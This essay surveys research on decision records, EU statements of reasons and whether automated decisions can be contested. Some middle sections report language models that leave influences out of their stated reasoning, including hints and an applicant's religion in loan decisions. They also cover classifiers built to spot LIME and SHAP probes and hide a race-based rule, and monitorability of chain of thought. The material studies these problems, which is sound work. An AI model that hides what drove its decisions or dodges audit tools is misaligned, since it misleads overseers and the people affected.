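- **Conformance** means that the record has the right form. The required fields are there, they aren't empty, and they don't contradict each other in ways that software can detect without understanding the rule.
- **Adequacy** means that the answers are specific enough to use. "Contact the responsible department" fills the field for challenges but wouldn't tell the applicant where to send a payslip.
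- **Fidelity** means that what the record states about the decision is true. The lender really did use the listed evidence and really did apply the cited rule.
- **Merits** concern whether the decision was right.

A sufficient record is adequate and faithful. The decision it records can still be wrong, so an accurate record of the loan refusal is faithful even though the refusal was based on the wrong income. Similarly, the European Court of Justice treats a missing or inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance.

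The four properties also differ in how they can be judged. Software can check conformance, but someone has to read the record to judge its adequacy. Judging fidelity requires evidence from outside the record, because a false record can have the same form as a true one. Brandes also treats the timing of the record as part of fidelity.

### What automatic checks miss

Brandes had earlier written a JSON Schema for decision records, which is a machine-readable specification of the fields a file must have and the kinds of value each may hold. Validating a file against the schema is the simplest of four checks:

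1. Structure: every required section is present and has the right type.
2. Profile: the record has the extra fields that its domain needs, such as image licensing.
3. Content: none of the 19 fields that hold the ten answers is empty.
4. Coherence: nine relations between fields hold. For example, the rule cites only evidence that the record lists, no evidence is dated after the decision, and the record dates from within 24 hours of it.

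The structure check is very weak. When Brandes replaced every value in a record with the emptiest one the schema permits, leaving all 19 answer fields blank, the file still passed. A lender could therefore hold thousands of valid records that have headings for the rule, the evidence and the appeal but nothing written under them.

Passing all four checks isn't enough either. The five example records distributed with the schema all pass, but they came from a template and use the same vague wording on how to challenge the decision, whether the dispute is about a dataset label or about admitting a piece of software. Another example applies a rule that depends on when a clinical trial began enrolling patients, but lists no evidence of that date.

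To see what each check detects, Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records and put a single defect in each copy. A required section was missing in 51 copies, an answer was blank in 60, a domain-specific field was missing in 23, and a relation between fields was broken in 30. The four checks together detected all 164 defects, but schema validation alone detected only the 51 missing sections.

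Nobody has sampled the defects in real decision records, so how often schema validation would catch them is unknown. It caught 31 per cent of the defects Brandes planted, but Brandes chose how many of each kind to plant, and another 100 missing sections would have raised the rate to 57 per cent with the same software. The four checks' perfect score also means little, because Brandes designed the checks and the defects to match.

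Two further records that Brandes constructed are more informative, because a single example is enough to show that something can pass every check. One concerns whether an item in a dataset should carry the label "medical device". The human annotators had split two to one, a model's preliminary label had matched the minority's, and a reviewer had chosen the final label under a written policy. Brandes rewrote the record so that everyone appeared to have agreed. The rewritten record passes all four checks and reads well. To discover the lie, someone would have to compare the record with the annotation platform's own log, which the reviewer didn't write. Zhao and colleagues found that this kind of outside evidence is necessary to establish that a log is complete.

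The other record accurately describes a mistaken decision. Under the rule, a change to a trial's primary outcome, the main result it sets out to measure, counts as material if it came after enrolment began. The software marked a change as material although it came before the study started. The record lists both dates and states that the software never compared them. It passes every check because none of the checks applies the rule, but a reader who applies it gets a different answer and can see from the record where to object.

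A few lines of code written for that one rule could have found every applicant whom the lender refused at 0.18 despite the limit of 0.20, and many other scoring decisions could be checked the same way. The wrong income is harder to detect because re-deriving the refusal won't reveal it. Only someone who knows what the applicant earns will notice, so the applicant is the obvious person to read the record, even though many record-keeping schemes are designed for auditors.

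### Statements of reasons in the EU

Since a lender has little reason to volunteer such a record, the law may have to require it. Brandes's leading example of a legally prescribed record of single decisions comes from the Digital Services Act, which governs online services in the EU. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 17 applies when a hosting service, such as a social network or a marketplace, restricts what someone has posted, suspends their account or stops their payments because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The service must give the user a statement of reasons no later than the day the restriction begins. The statement has to include:

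- the restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision;
- any use of automated means;
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it;
- the user's options for redress, such as an internal complaint or a court.

The duty doesn't apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, or where the service has no contact details for the user.

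The information must be as specific "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, object that this standard has no benchmark, so platforms end up deciding how much detail to give. But the same provision also requires enough information for users to exercise their options for redress effectively. This requirement is close to Brandes's idea of adequacy, and a court could apply it by asking what a user could have argued using the statement.

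Online platforms must also send their statements to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them in November 2026. The European Commission's *API and Schema* describes free-text fields for the facts and for why the content broke the rule, fields for whether software detected the content and made the decision, and end dates for restrictions. Each statement gets a unique identifier, so researchers and regulators can cite the same one.

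Brandes applied the ten questions to this 35-field schema to see how they work on a format designed for another purpose. The schema's fields allow a full answer to four of the questions, a partial answer to two and no answer to the other four, one of which is how to challenge the decision. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database omits redress options because they matter only to the user who receives the statement.

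That is a fair reason, but it means the public can't use the database to check whether platforms tell users how to complain. Outsiders also can't judge whether a platform was right, because the database leaves out the content itself. Statements drop out of the search function after six months, and the Commission moves the downloadable files to an internal archive after 18 months.

### What 25 platforms wrote

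A schema limits what platforms can report but doesn't determine what they write in the free-text fields. To find out what they write there, Brandes put the database's 396 platforms in random order and took one statement from each until 25 platforms had supplied one. Nearly all the statements date from 2 November 2026, and the 25 platforms include Reddit, Airbnb and several national marketplaces.

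| What a reader needs to know | Room in the schema | Statements with a full answer | Statements with a partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone asserted, and who | partial | 7 | 18 |
| Why the matter was still open | none | 0 | 1 |
| The material used | full | 7 | 18 |
| Who or what decided | full | 25 | 0 |
| The rule and its application | full | 7 | 18 |
| The status, its scope and duration | full | 25 | 0 |
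| What the status doesn't establish | partial | 0 | 5 |
| What must stay true | none | 1 | 0 |
| Whether anyone can re-derive it | none | 0 | 0 |
| How to challenge it | none | 0 | 0 |

The statements are good at recording who decided and what happened but poor at explaining how the rule applied to the item, even though the schema has a field for this. In 18 of the 25 statements, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Fifteen of these only repeated the ground or category, described the process, or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but didn't identify anything in the item that broke it. Brandes had predicted in writing that platforms would mostly answer this question in full.

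In the best statement, a platform explained that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions it didn't use. The developer can check and dispute that claim. One platform rejected a picture for a "Photo Quality Issue", which at least narrows down the problem. Brandes counted that reason as a full answer under the coding rule as written, but not under a stricter reading that required a fact about the particular item. Under the stricter reading, 24 of the 25 statements failed to explain why the item fell under the rule.

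Platforms made some entries only to get the form accepted. One wrote "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another disclosed that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision instead so that it could upload the statement.

The study is small, and no independent person has repeated the coding. A language model graded the statements, a separate language-model agent reviewed the grades, and Brandes checked them. Brandes adopted the stricter reading 13 statements into the coding, and therefore reports both counts. But larger studies that Ranucci and colleagues cite found similar results. In one, nearly half the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category label, and in another the free text was often formulaic and machine-generated.

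Brandes found no statement that named a route of challenge, but looked only at the public entries. Article 17 requires redress information in the statement that goes to the user, so the platforms may have complied fully. The statements users receive may also explain more than the public entries do, although GFF, a German civil rights organisation, alleges in a complaint about YouTube that they often don't. GFF also alleges that users can't argue against a mistaken decision when they can't tell what it was based on.

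Part of the vagueness may come from the form. Ranucci and colleagues report an estimate that over 99.8 per cent of statements rely on the platform's own terms rather than a law. Platforms must also choose one category from a fixed list, which includes both "unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products" and "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". A marketplace that removes a dangerous toy can truthfully choose either, because its terms ban dangerous toys. Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model sort passages from 447 policy documents into the categories, and the catch-all accounted for 21.4 per cent of its choices. That figure is shaky, since only about 30 per cent of the model's specific assignments matched a human annotator's on a test sample, but the overlap is visible in the category list itself.

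One recommendation is to use a different form for each type of service, with more compulsory fields. Separate forms for marketplaces and social networks would probably help. Adding compulsory fields is less promising by itself, because the facts field was already compulsory when someone typed "VIDE" into it. A regulator might achieve more by reading a random sample of statements each month and asking the platforms behind the worst ones to explain them.

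### A record of an agent's reasoning

Platforms write statements of reasons for users and the public, while *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record that other software reads. Its schema covers the reasoning of AI agents. The main rule is that an agent may not make any lasting change, such as saving a memory or approving a plan, without a record that contains a verdict. The fields include the claim, the type of reasoning it needs, the evidence, the objections, the tests the claim failed and whatever is missing. The verdict is to accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject the claim.

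The paper illustrates this with an invented flood rescue. A planning program selects a short channel as a boat's route, and a prediction model estimates a 0.92 chance of success. But the model's scores show that conditions are very unlike those it can predict reliably. The record therefore gets the verdict "defer", lists a current observation of the channel as the missing evidence, and includes a proposal to send a drone. The drone finds debris. A revised record marks the route as rejected, the original stays on file, and the boat takes a longer way round.

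The field for missing evidence could have prevented the lender's mistake. If the lender's records had to name anything that could change the result, software could have flagged the income figure as old and deferred the decision until the applicant sent payslips. Brandes's record only makes the mistake easier to find afterwards. Someone would still have had to set up the software to treat old income figures as a problem.

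TRACE would be less useful to the applicant after a refusal. Brandes notes that it has no fields for how long a status holds, what the status doesn't establish or how to challenge it. Chang and Chang also limit the verdict to how well the evidence supports a claim, and leave the decision to act to the program that reads the record, which applies its own policy. A cautious program may refuse to act on a claim that another would accept. The lender could use both formats, citing a TRACE record as part of the material for refusal 4471 and stating separately who adopted the result and where to appeal.

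Both formats have the same weakness on fidelity. Chang and Chang acknowledge that a program can pass every test by filling in the fields with invented evidence. They haven't yet measured whether the records improve anything, though they name results that would count against the schema. For example, they would consider it "an archive, not an instrument" if an agent required to keep such records did no better than an identical agent without that requirement.

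### How staff respond to record-keeping

People can also tamper with records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who worked with algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that keeping records had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. One wrote that employees had become more serious about documenting what was relevant. But 23 respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping.

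In the most serious account, a respondent had seen people alter information en masse to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit. The survey is weaker evidence that staff falsify records than Brandes's citation of it suggests. Falsification appears in the researchers' general list of ways to undermine record-keeping, but the respondents' quoted accounts include only this one case of wholesale alteration. The sample also can't show how common such behaviour is, because the respondents came from an online recruitment platform, most had no more than five years' experience, and they were describing their own workplaces.

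The survey does show why fidelity must be tested separately. The researchers also list milder tactics, such as delaying an entry, omitting something, or putting an event in a more flattering category. A loan officer under pressure to follow the model could glance at the score and record every case as "reviewed", and a hash chain would not expose this.

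## Whether the stated reasons produced the decision

A loan officer who records a review that never happened knows the entry is false, but people can also give a reason in good faith and be wrong about why they made a decision. A language model can likewise write a sensible reason that had little influence on its answer.

### The reason that moved the decider

Philosophers distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) illustrate the difference with John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since a doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

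An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know both the normative and the motivating reason. Suppose a lender writes that the applicant's debts are too high for their income. This is a normative reason, and the applicant can check the figures and ask whether the lender has such a rule. But if the lender actually refused because of the applicant's religion, correcting the figures may achieve nothing, because the lender can look for another respectable reason. The applicant also won't know that they may have a claim for discrimination. The motivating reason alone isn't enough either. Learning that the income entry strongly affected the model's output helps the applicant only if they can name a rule, such as the accuracy requirement, that the lender broke by relying on that entry.

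### Justifying a model that nobody can explain

Babic and colleagues think that people should ask for normative reasons rather than motivating ones when a model is complex. They argue that nobody can say what led a large neural network to a decision, but people can still judge whether the decision is acceptable. Doctors have long trusted paracetamol without fully knowing how it works, because they trust the trials and the regulators. A rule can also be easy to understand and still not deserve trust, as would be true of a formula for allocating donor organs that penalised patients for driving red sports cars.

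Babic and colleagues' main analogy is with appeals in American federal courts. An appeal judge accepts the trial judge's written reasons as the reasons for the decision and asks whether they are sound. If the trial judge is a former prosecutor, the appeal judge may suspect them of favouring the police, but that suspicion has no legal weight. Babic and colleagues allow for "extreme exceptions", such as evidence that the trial judge took a bribe.

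The exception is broad for decisions about loans, jobs and benefits. A bribe matters, even if the written opinion is flawless, because it is a forbidden motive, and discrimination law forbids many others, including religion, race and sex. The analogy also assumes that the trial judge's reasons were on file before anyone appealed, whereas Babic and colleagues accept justifications that an organisation writes after the decision. They reply that a justification isn't a report of a motive, so writing it late doesn't make it false. But if the organisation has already seen the complaint, its justification may be a mere rationalisation, which is partly why American courts refuse new grounds from government agencies.

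One of Babic and colleagues' own examples shows how hard it is to leave causes out of a justification. A hundred patients are waiting for kidneys. An algorithm gives the first 50 places to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Babic and colleagues find this ranking hard to justify, but say someone could defend the same list if a coin toss had produced it. That defense works only if a coin toss did produce the list, so a justification that appeals to a fair procedure needs an accurate explanation of how the decision was made.

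In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) want organisations to tell people which norms and values guide a system, and to support this with descriptive records that show whether the organisation followed them. Their proposal excludes generated texts that merely rationalise individual outputs.

### How LIME and SHAP find reasons for a score

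Feature-attribution methods try to explain a score by estimating how much each input contributed to it. One of the best known, LIME, works like this:

1. It makes many altered copies of the application, with different incomes, debts and so on.
2. It gets the model's score for each copy.
3. It fits a simple linear formula to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original.
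4. It reports the formula's coefficients as the importance of each input.

The formula describes the model only around one applicant. As Babic and colleagues explain, a straight line that touches a curve at one point can't follow it everywhere, so the formula for another applicant has different coefficients even though the model is the same.

SHAP, the other leading method, uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result among the players in a game. Babic and colleagues give the example of a shared taxi that costs $10 for Alice alone, $15 for Bob alone and $20 for both. Alice adds $10 to the fare if she joins first and $5 if she joins second, so her share is the average, $7.50, which leaves $12.50 for Bob. SHAP treats the inputs as the riders and the score as the fare.

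Suppose a typical applicant scores 0.11 with the lender's model. With the refused applicant's income entry and everything else typical, the score is 0.13. With their credit history and everything else typical, it is 0.15, and with both it is 0.23. The Shapley values are:

- income: ½ × [(0.13 − 0.11) + (0.23 − 0.15)] = 0.05
- credit history: ½ × [(0.15 − 0.11) + (0.23 − 0.13)] = 0.07

These add up to 0.12, the whole difference between 0.11 and 0.23. A letter that named only the largest factor would give credit history as the reason. But with a typical income the applicant would have scored 0.15 and got the loan, so the wrong income entry was enough to change the decision. An applicant who trusted the letter would dispute their credit history instead of sending the payslips.

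LIME and SHAP can also give different results when neither is faulty. If the model treats all incomes between €1,500 and €2,200 alike, a LIME analysis that tests only incomes close to €1,900 will give income almost no weight. SHAP compares €1,900 with typical incomes, so it may give income a large weight. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that popular attribution methods often ranked different inputs as most important, and that data scientists tended to choose between the methods by rules of thumb.

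LIME and SHAP test a model on altered copies of an application. These copies often look unlike any real application, so a dishonest lender could use software that recognises them and treats them differently. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that decided real cases by a sensitive attribute such as race but applied a harmless rule to inputs that looked artificial. LIME and SHAP often reported the factor used in the harmless rule as the main one. An ombudsman who receives only the attributions can't detect this, but one who can test the model on realistic applications might.

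### Planting a hint in the prompt

Language models can state their own reasons. Many write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Researchers usually test whether this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what influenced the answer, by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
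3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they count the hint as influential.
4. For those cases, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. A second language model usually does the reading.
5. They divide the number of acknowledged hints by the number of influential ones.

*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses only wrong hints on questions that the model otherwise gets right, so that a change in its answer is more likely to come from the hint. It also avoids multiple-choice questions, where a model could guess the hinted answer.

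The best-known results are in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it followed 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The models acknowledged hints presented as their own earlier answer least often (35.5 per cent) and hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key most often (79.4 per cent). Larger models were not consistently more likely to acknowledge hints.

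Young also compared the private reasoning with the answer a user sees. A rough keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the private passages but only 28.6 per cent of the visible answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A refused applicant would normally get the visible answer, so an organisation that wants to give the model's reasons can't simply copy them from that answer.

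Newer commercial models still follow hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on research at Redwood Research, covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most but rarely mentioned them. Outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning from these and other recent commercial models, which makes them hard to compare with older models. A lender using such a model could therefore file only the summary.

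All 30 models acknowledged correct hints less often than wrong ones. Part of the difference arises because a model that failed a question once may solve it on the second try. But after the researchers removed questions that the model sometimes got right unaided, the median gap was still 19 percentage points. An undisclosed influence may therefore be especially hard to notice when the result is right.

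The percentages depend heavily on how the answers are graded. In Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), one method counted 69.7 per cent of 10,276 influenced answers as faithful and another counted 82.6 per cent. For one model, the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent. The paper concludes that such a rate isn't an objective property of a model. The Redwood post reports failing to reproduce the low 2025 figure for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that the choice of judge explains part of the difference. Comparing a 2025 figure with a 2026 one is therefore a poor way to tell whether models have become more candid.

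If a model's stated reasoning leaves out an influence, that doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) points out that any short account of a network's parallel computation must omit something. When the researchers gave models more computation at answer time, the models acknowledged hints up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. The researchers also found that an unmentioned hint can change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that such reasoning often isn't purely a rationalisation after the fact. The written steps may lead to the model's conclusion even when something unmentioned influences which steps it writes.

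*LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, which covers 11 models, reports that unacknowledged influence is common with simple hints but close to the baseline with hints that take some computation to use. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the research organisation METR, suggests that the reasoning may contain enough for developers to monitor their models. A developer watching for bad behaviour can tolerate some omissions, but an applicant needs the reasons for one particular refusal. An applicant's religion or sex also takes no computation to use, like the simple hints whose influence often went unacknowledged.

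### One sentence about religion

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such influences in loan decisions. They had language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, each in two versions that differed in one feature. They counted a feature as an influence if changing it flipped decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other. They called the influence unverbalised if the model cited the feature as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the flipped cases.

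A single sentence about the applicant's religion could change Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model rejected the first, and the stated reason was the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It approved the second, and the stated reason was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its stated reasons included religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

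The debt ratio was accurate and relevant, and either letter would have looked acceptable to a reviewer who saw only one application. Only a comparison of the two applications shows that the ratio didn't determine the decision. The refused applicant could not have proved this by checking the figures.

The study tested seven models from 2025. Five favoured women in loan decisions without citing sex as a reason, and two favoured applications in a formal tone. When the researchers planted secret biases in a model, the method found 85 per cent of them. But it tests only features that another language model proposed, and changing one feature may accidentally alter something else, though a check for this removed 42 per cent of the candidates. The method also measures only averages. A gap of 3.7 points shows that religion influenced the model, but most refused applicants would have been refused under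 either version, and a changed decision in a single pair may be due to chance.

### What an agent reads through its tools

An agent that handles refunds looks up much of its information. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects what a model writes in its reasoning. They gave 15 open-weight models a question, such as how a county should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a clue to the user's outlook, for example a political leaning. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and it was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the outlook.

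In every model, the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer less often when the clue came through a tool, and less often when it was raw material. The share of tailored answers with such a record was between 8 and 77 percentage points lower for tools than for messages, depending on the model. Gema and colleagues calculate how often a model follows a clue without recording it as

unrecorded share = share that follow the clue × (1 − share of those that record it)

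If an agent follows a clue in half of all cases and records doing so in 40 per cent of those, it follows the clue without recording it in 30 per cent of all cases (0.5 × 0.6). Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably eliminate these omissions.

The researchers wrote the tool calls themselves, and the questions asked for opinions instead of decisions under a policy. Still, a refund agent that reads order histories and old emails works in the conditions where these models recorded the least.

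### Finding the step that made the difference

Investigators can also ignore what an agent wrote and test which step mattered. Mahale proposes rerunning a decision with one step drawn again, so that it may come out differently, and measuring the average change in the outcome. The answer depends on what happens to the later steps:

- for the marginal total effect, they choose again with fresh randomness;
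- for the common-random-numbers total effect, they choose again but reuse the random draws from the original run;
- for the direct effect, they repeat exactly what they did originally.

Subtracting the direct effect from the common-random-numbers effect gives the mediated effect, which is the influence a step had by changing later steps.

Mahale tried this on an artificial chain of four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. The first and third steps don't affect the outcome. The second, a retrieval, is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the fourth, a tool call, copies the retrieval nine times in ten. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call. In the original run both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

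| Step redrawn | Marginal total effect | Common-random-numbers total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3. No influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random draws, the irrelevant first step appears as important as the retrieval, because redoing it also gives the retrieval a new draw. Reusing the original draws fixes this, but a step can then have zero measured effect without being irrelevant. In about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval, so changing the retrieval also changes the tool call in the other direction. The two changes cancel out, and the retrieval gets an effect of exactly zero even though it was decisive.

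Investigators also have to decide whether they are looking for the step that settled the outcome or the step that affected it most. A rule from earlier work by Shah picks the last step with a detectable effect, which is roughly where the outcome became inevitable. The rule picked the tool call in all 60 runs of the chain, but in 52 of them the retrieval had the largest effect when measured with common random numbers. Mahale considers both answers defensible. If a refund agent retrieved an outdated returns policy, the customer would find it more useful to know about the retrieval, because that is the mistake to contest.

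The estimators matched hand calculations on artificial chains like this one, but they miss effects that arise only when two steps change together. Mahale designed an experiment to test whether signals from ordinary monitoring tools, such as how long a step took, point to the steps that mattered, but had no live system to run it on. Nobody has yet tried the random-draw matching method on a language model, and no company has tried to keep the records that Mahale specifies.

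Those records would have to include each step's inputs and outputs, any outside data as it was at the time, the exact software and hardware, and the source of every random draw. Developers can easily record the random draws if they plan for it, but they can't do so afterward. Some steps, such as one that pays out money, can't safely be rerun. If the decisive step is a call to a language model, investigators still have to find out what in the prompt influenced the output.

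### People misreport their reasons too

People are often wrong about the reasons for their own decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained a choice they hadn't made.

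Babic and colleagues cite research on judges to argue that an opinion may not reveal what caused a ruling. In one study, Danziger and colleagues (2011) found that Israeli parole boards granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after each food break. Critics reply that the order of cases wasn't random, so hunger may not explain the pattern.

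These findings undermine the idea that a human signature guarantees a true reason, but a model is still easier to investigate than a person. Nobody can show a loan officer the same application 2,500 times, with the applicant's religion changed, without the officer remembering the last one. Arcuschin and colleagues were able to run the equivalent test on a model, and an organisation that uses a model could do the same before anyone complains.

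### When a stated reason binds and when it misleads

A reason can bind a decider even if it didn't cause the decision. On Schauer's account, giving the reason creates the commitment, whatever the decider was thinking. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that it doesn't lend to people whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income. If the applicant's debts are actually 35 per cent of their income, they can demand that the lender withdraw the refusal without proving what caused the model's decision. But the stated reason must be durable, or the lender can replace it once the applicant shows that it doesn't apply.

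Telling an applicant "Your debt ratio was a concern" commits the lender to much less than stating a fixed limit would. Claude Sonnet 4 could treat the same ratio as decisive in one case and outweighed in the next because it wasn't applying any fixed limit. A duty to give reasons would constrain such a system more if it required the lender to state the rule as well as the factor.

Organisations can also design a system so that the stated reason is the cause of the decision. The lender's software refuses applicants because it compares their score with 0.20, and anyone with access can check this by changing the score to 0.19, which removes the refusal. Only the origin of the applicant's 0.23 is uncertain, so the lender can state the comparison as fact and present any attribution as an estimate, naming the method. Young mentions a similar approach for language models, in which the model translates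 a question into program code and ordinary software works out the answer. A shop could have a model read the customer's message and ordinary code apply the 30-day limit. This doesn't work for open-ended judgments, such as whether a customer's excuse is believable.

Recording a model's reasoning during the decision prevents later invention, but the record can still omit things that influenced the decision. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) proposes a system that records each step of a model's reasoning as it happens, because an account assembled afterwards is poor evidence of how the decision came about. In the hint tests, however, the models also wrote their reasoning before they answered, and it still left out influences. Seck's benchmark of 11 insurance appeals measured whether the system was right and whether it referred doubtful cases to a person, not whether the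 recorded reasons caused the results.

A stated reason that didn't cause the decision misleads people who rely on it. An applicant may spend a year paying off debts that didn't affect the decision, or drop a complaint because the letter sounds reasonable. The most serious case is when a forbidden factor influenced the decision, because a plausible substitute reason makes people less likely to look further. Individual letters can't reveal that influence, so a regulator would also have to require paired tests like those of Arcuschin and colleagues.

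## What evidence is enough to overturn a decision

An applicant who contests a lender's refusal has to show that it was wrong, even if they know exactly why the lender refused them. An applicant who accepts the refusal needs only recourse, which means advice for next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König, in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse by what has to change. Recourse assumes that the applicant would not have repaid the loan, so good advice has to change the applicant's finances as well as the lender's decision. An applicant who contests a refusal claims that they would have repaid, so only the decision has to change.

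People need different information to challenge a decision than to improve their chances of a better one. Advice about savings or debts is useful for improving their chances because they can act on it. Huang and Grote observe that a challenge often depends on features people can't easily change, such as race, sex or age, because decision-makers tend to be barred from using those features. A lender could send every refused applicant sound financial advice without giving any of them a reason to doubt the refusal.

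### Three versions of one decision

Freiesleben and colleagues hold deciders to their own standards, since most disputes never reach a court and end in negotiation. They compare the decision a lender actually made with two that it would have wanted to make. If 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

- The normatively correct decision is d* = y, where y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not.
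- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x stands for the applicant's true details, p(x) for the true probability that someone with those details repays, and τ (tau) for the threshold the lender has chosen.
- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise, where x̃ stands for the details on file and p̂ for the model's estimate.

In the running example, τ is 0.80 because the lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 0.20. The applicant's estimated probability of repaying was 0.77. A decision is "normatively correct" if it achieves the lender's aim of lending to people who repay, whether or not the lender's aims or threshold are fair.

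If the model is accurate, 77 of every 100 people whom the lender refuses at a predicted default risk of 0.23 would have repaid. Those 77 refusals are normatively incorrect, but nobody can tell which ones they are, because none of the 100 people received the loan. All 100 refusals are epistemically correct, since the lender accepted mistakes of this kind when it set the threshold. In practice, most challenges therefore have to show that the lender misjudged the risk.

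Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for a challenge to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Facts that the model leaves out |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true details put the risk within the lender's limit | Wrong inputs, or equally good models that disagree |
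| Somewhere contestability | The lender would decide wrongly about someone with similar details | Counterfactuals or Anchors that clash with common sense |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar details | LIME results that clash with common sense |

They argue that only normative and epistemic contestability justify overturning a decision, because nearly every model is wrong about somebody. They also prove that an epistemically incorrect decision implies an error nearby, but the proof assumes that the file is accurate. In the loan case, the model might be right about every possible applicant, and the refusal would still be wrong because the lender gave the model the details of someone who earns €1,900. A search for faults in the model would then find nothing.

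### What explanations of the model can prove

Many researchers expect explanations of a model to help people contest its decisions. If an explanation clashes with common sense, the model may have made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues examine this idea for three methods and assume for the sake of argument that common sense is right.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. One experiment used German credit records to build a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants by a series of simple questions. The tree refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Two such similar applications should get the same answer, so the tree must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344.

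LIME fits a simple formula to a model's results around one applicant. Here it gave the loan amount a positive weight, as if asking for more money made this applicant a safer borrower. If that is wrong, some of the tree's estimates near the applicant are wrong too, but they could all still be on the correct side of the threshold.

An artificial model adapted from the paper's counterexamples shows both problems. Each applicant is described only by a number x between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repaying, and the threshold is 0.5. The model wrongly estimates this probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

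| x | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | refuse | approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | approve | approve |

Approving the loan at x = 0.26 is a mistake, but an applicant at 0.20 could still cite that approval in a complaint. Around 0.60, LIME would show that the estimate falls as x rises, yet the decision there is correct.

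Anchors, the third method, looks for conditions that are enough to fix the model's decision for applicants like this one. A simpler tree refused everyone who had certain checking-account codes and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. That might clash with a lender's rule, learned from experience, that people who want long loans and have substantial savings deserve approval. Freiesleben and colleagues again conclude that the clash proves only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near this applicant's case. Their argument is weaker here, because their counterexample concerns a person whom the lender's rule doesn't cover. If the lender's rule is right and covers the applicant, the refusal was a mistake, and the applicant doesn't need Anchors to see it. But the rule is hard to prove, because large debts can outweigh savings.

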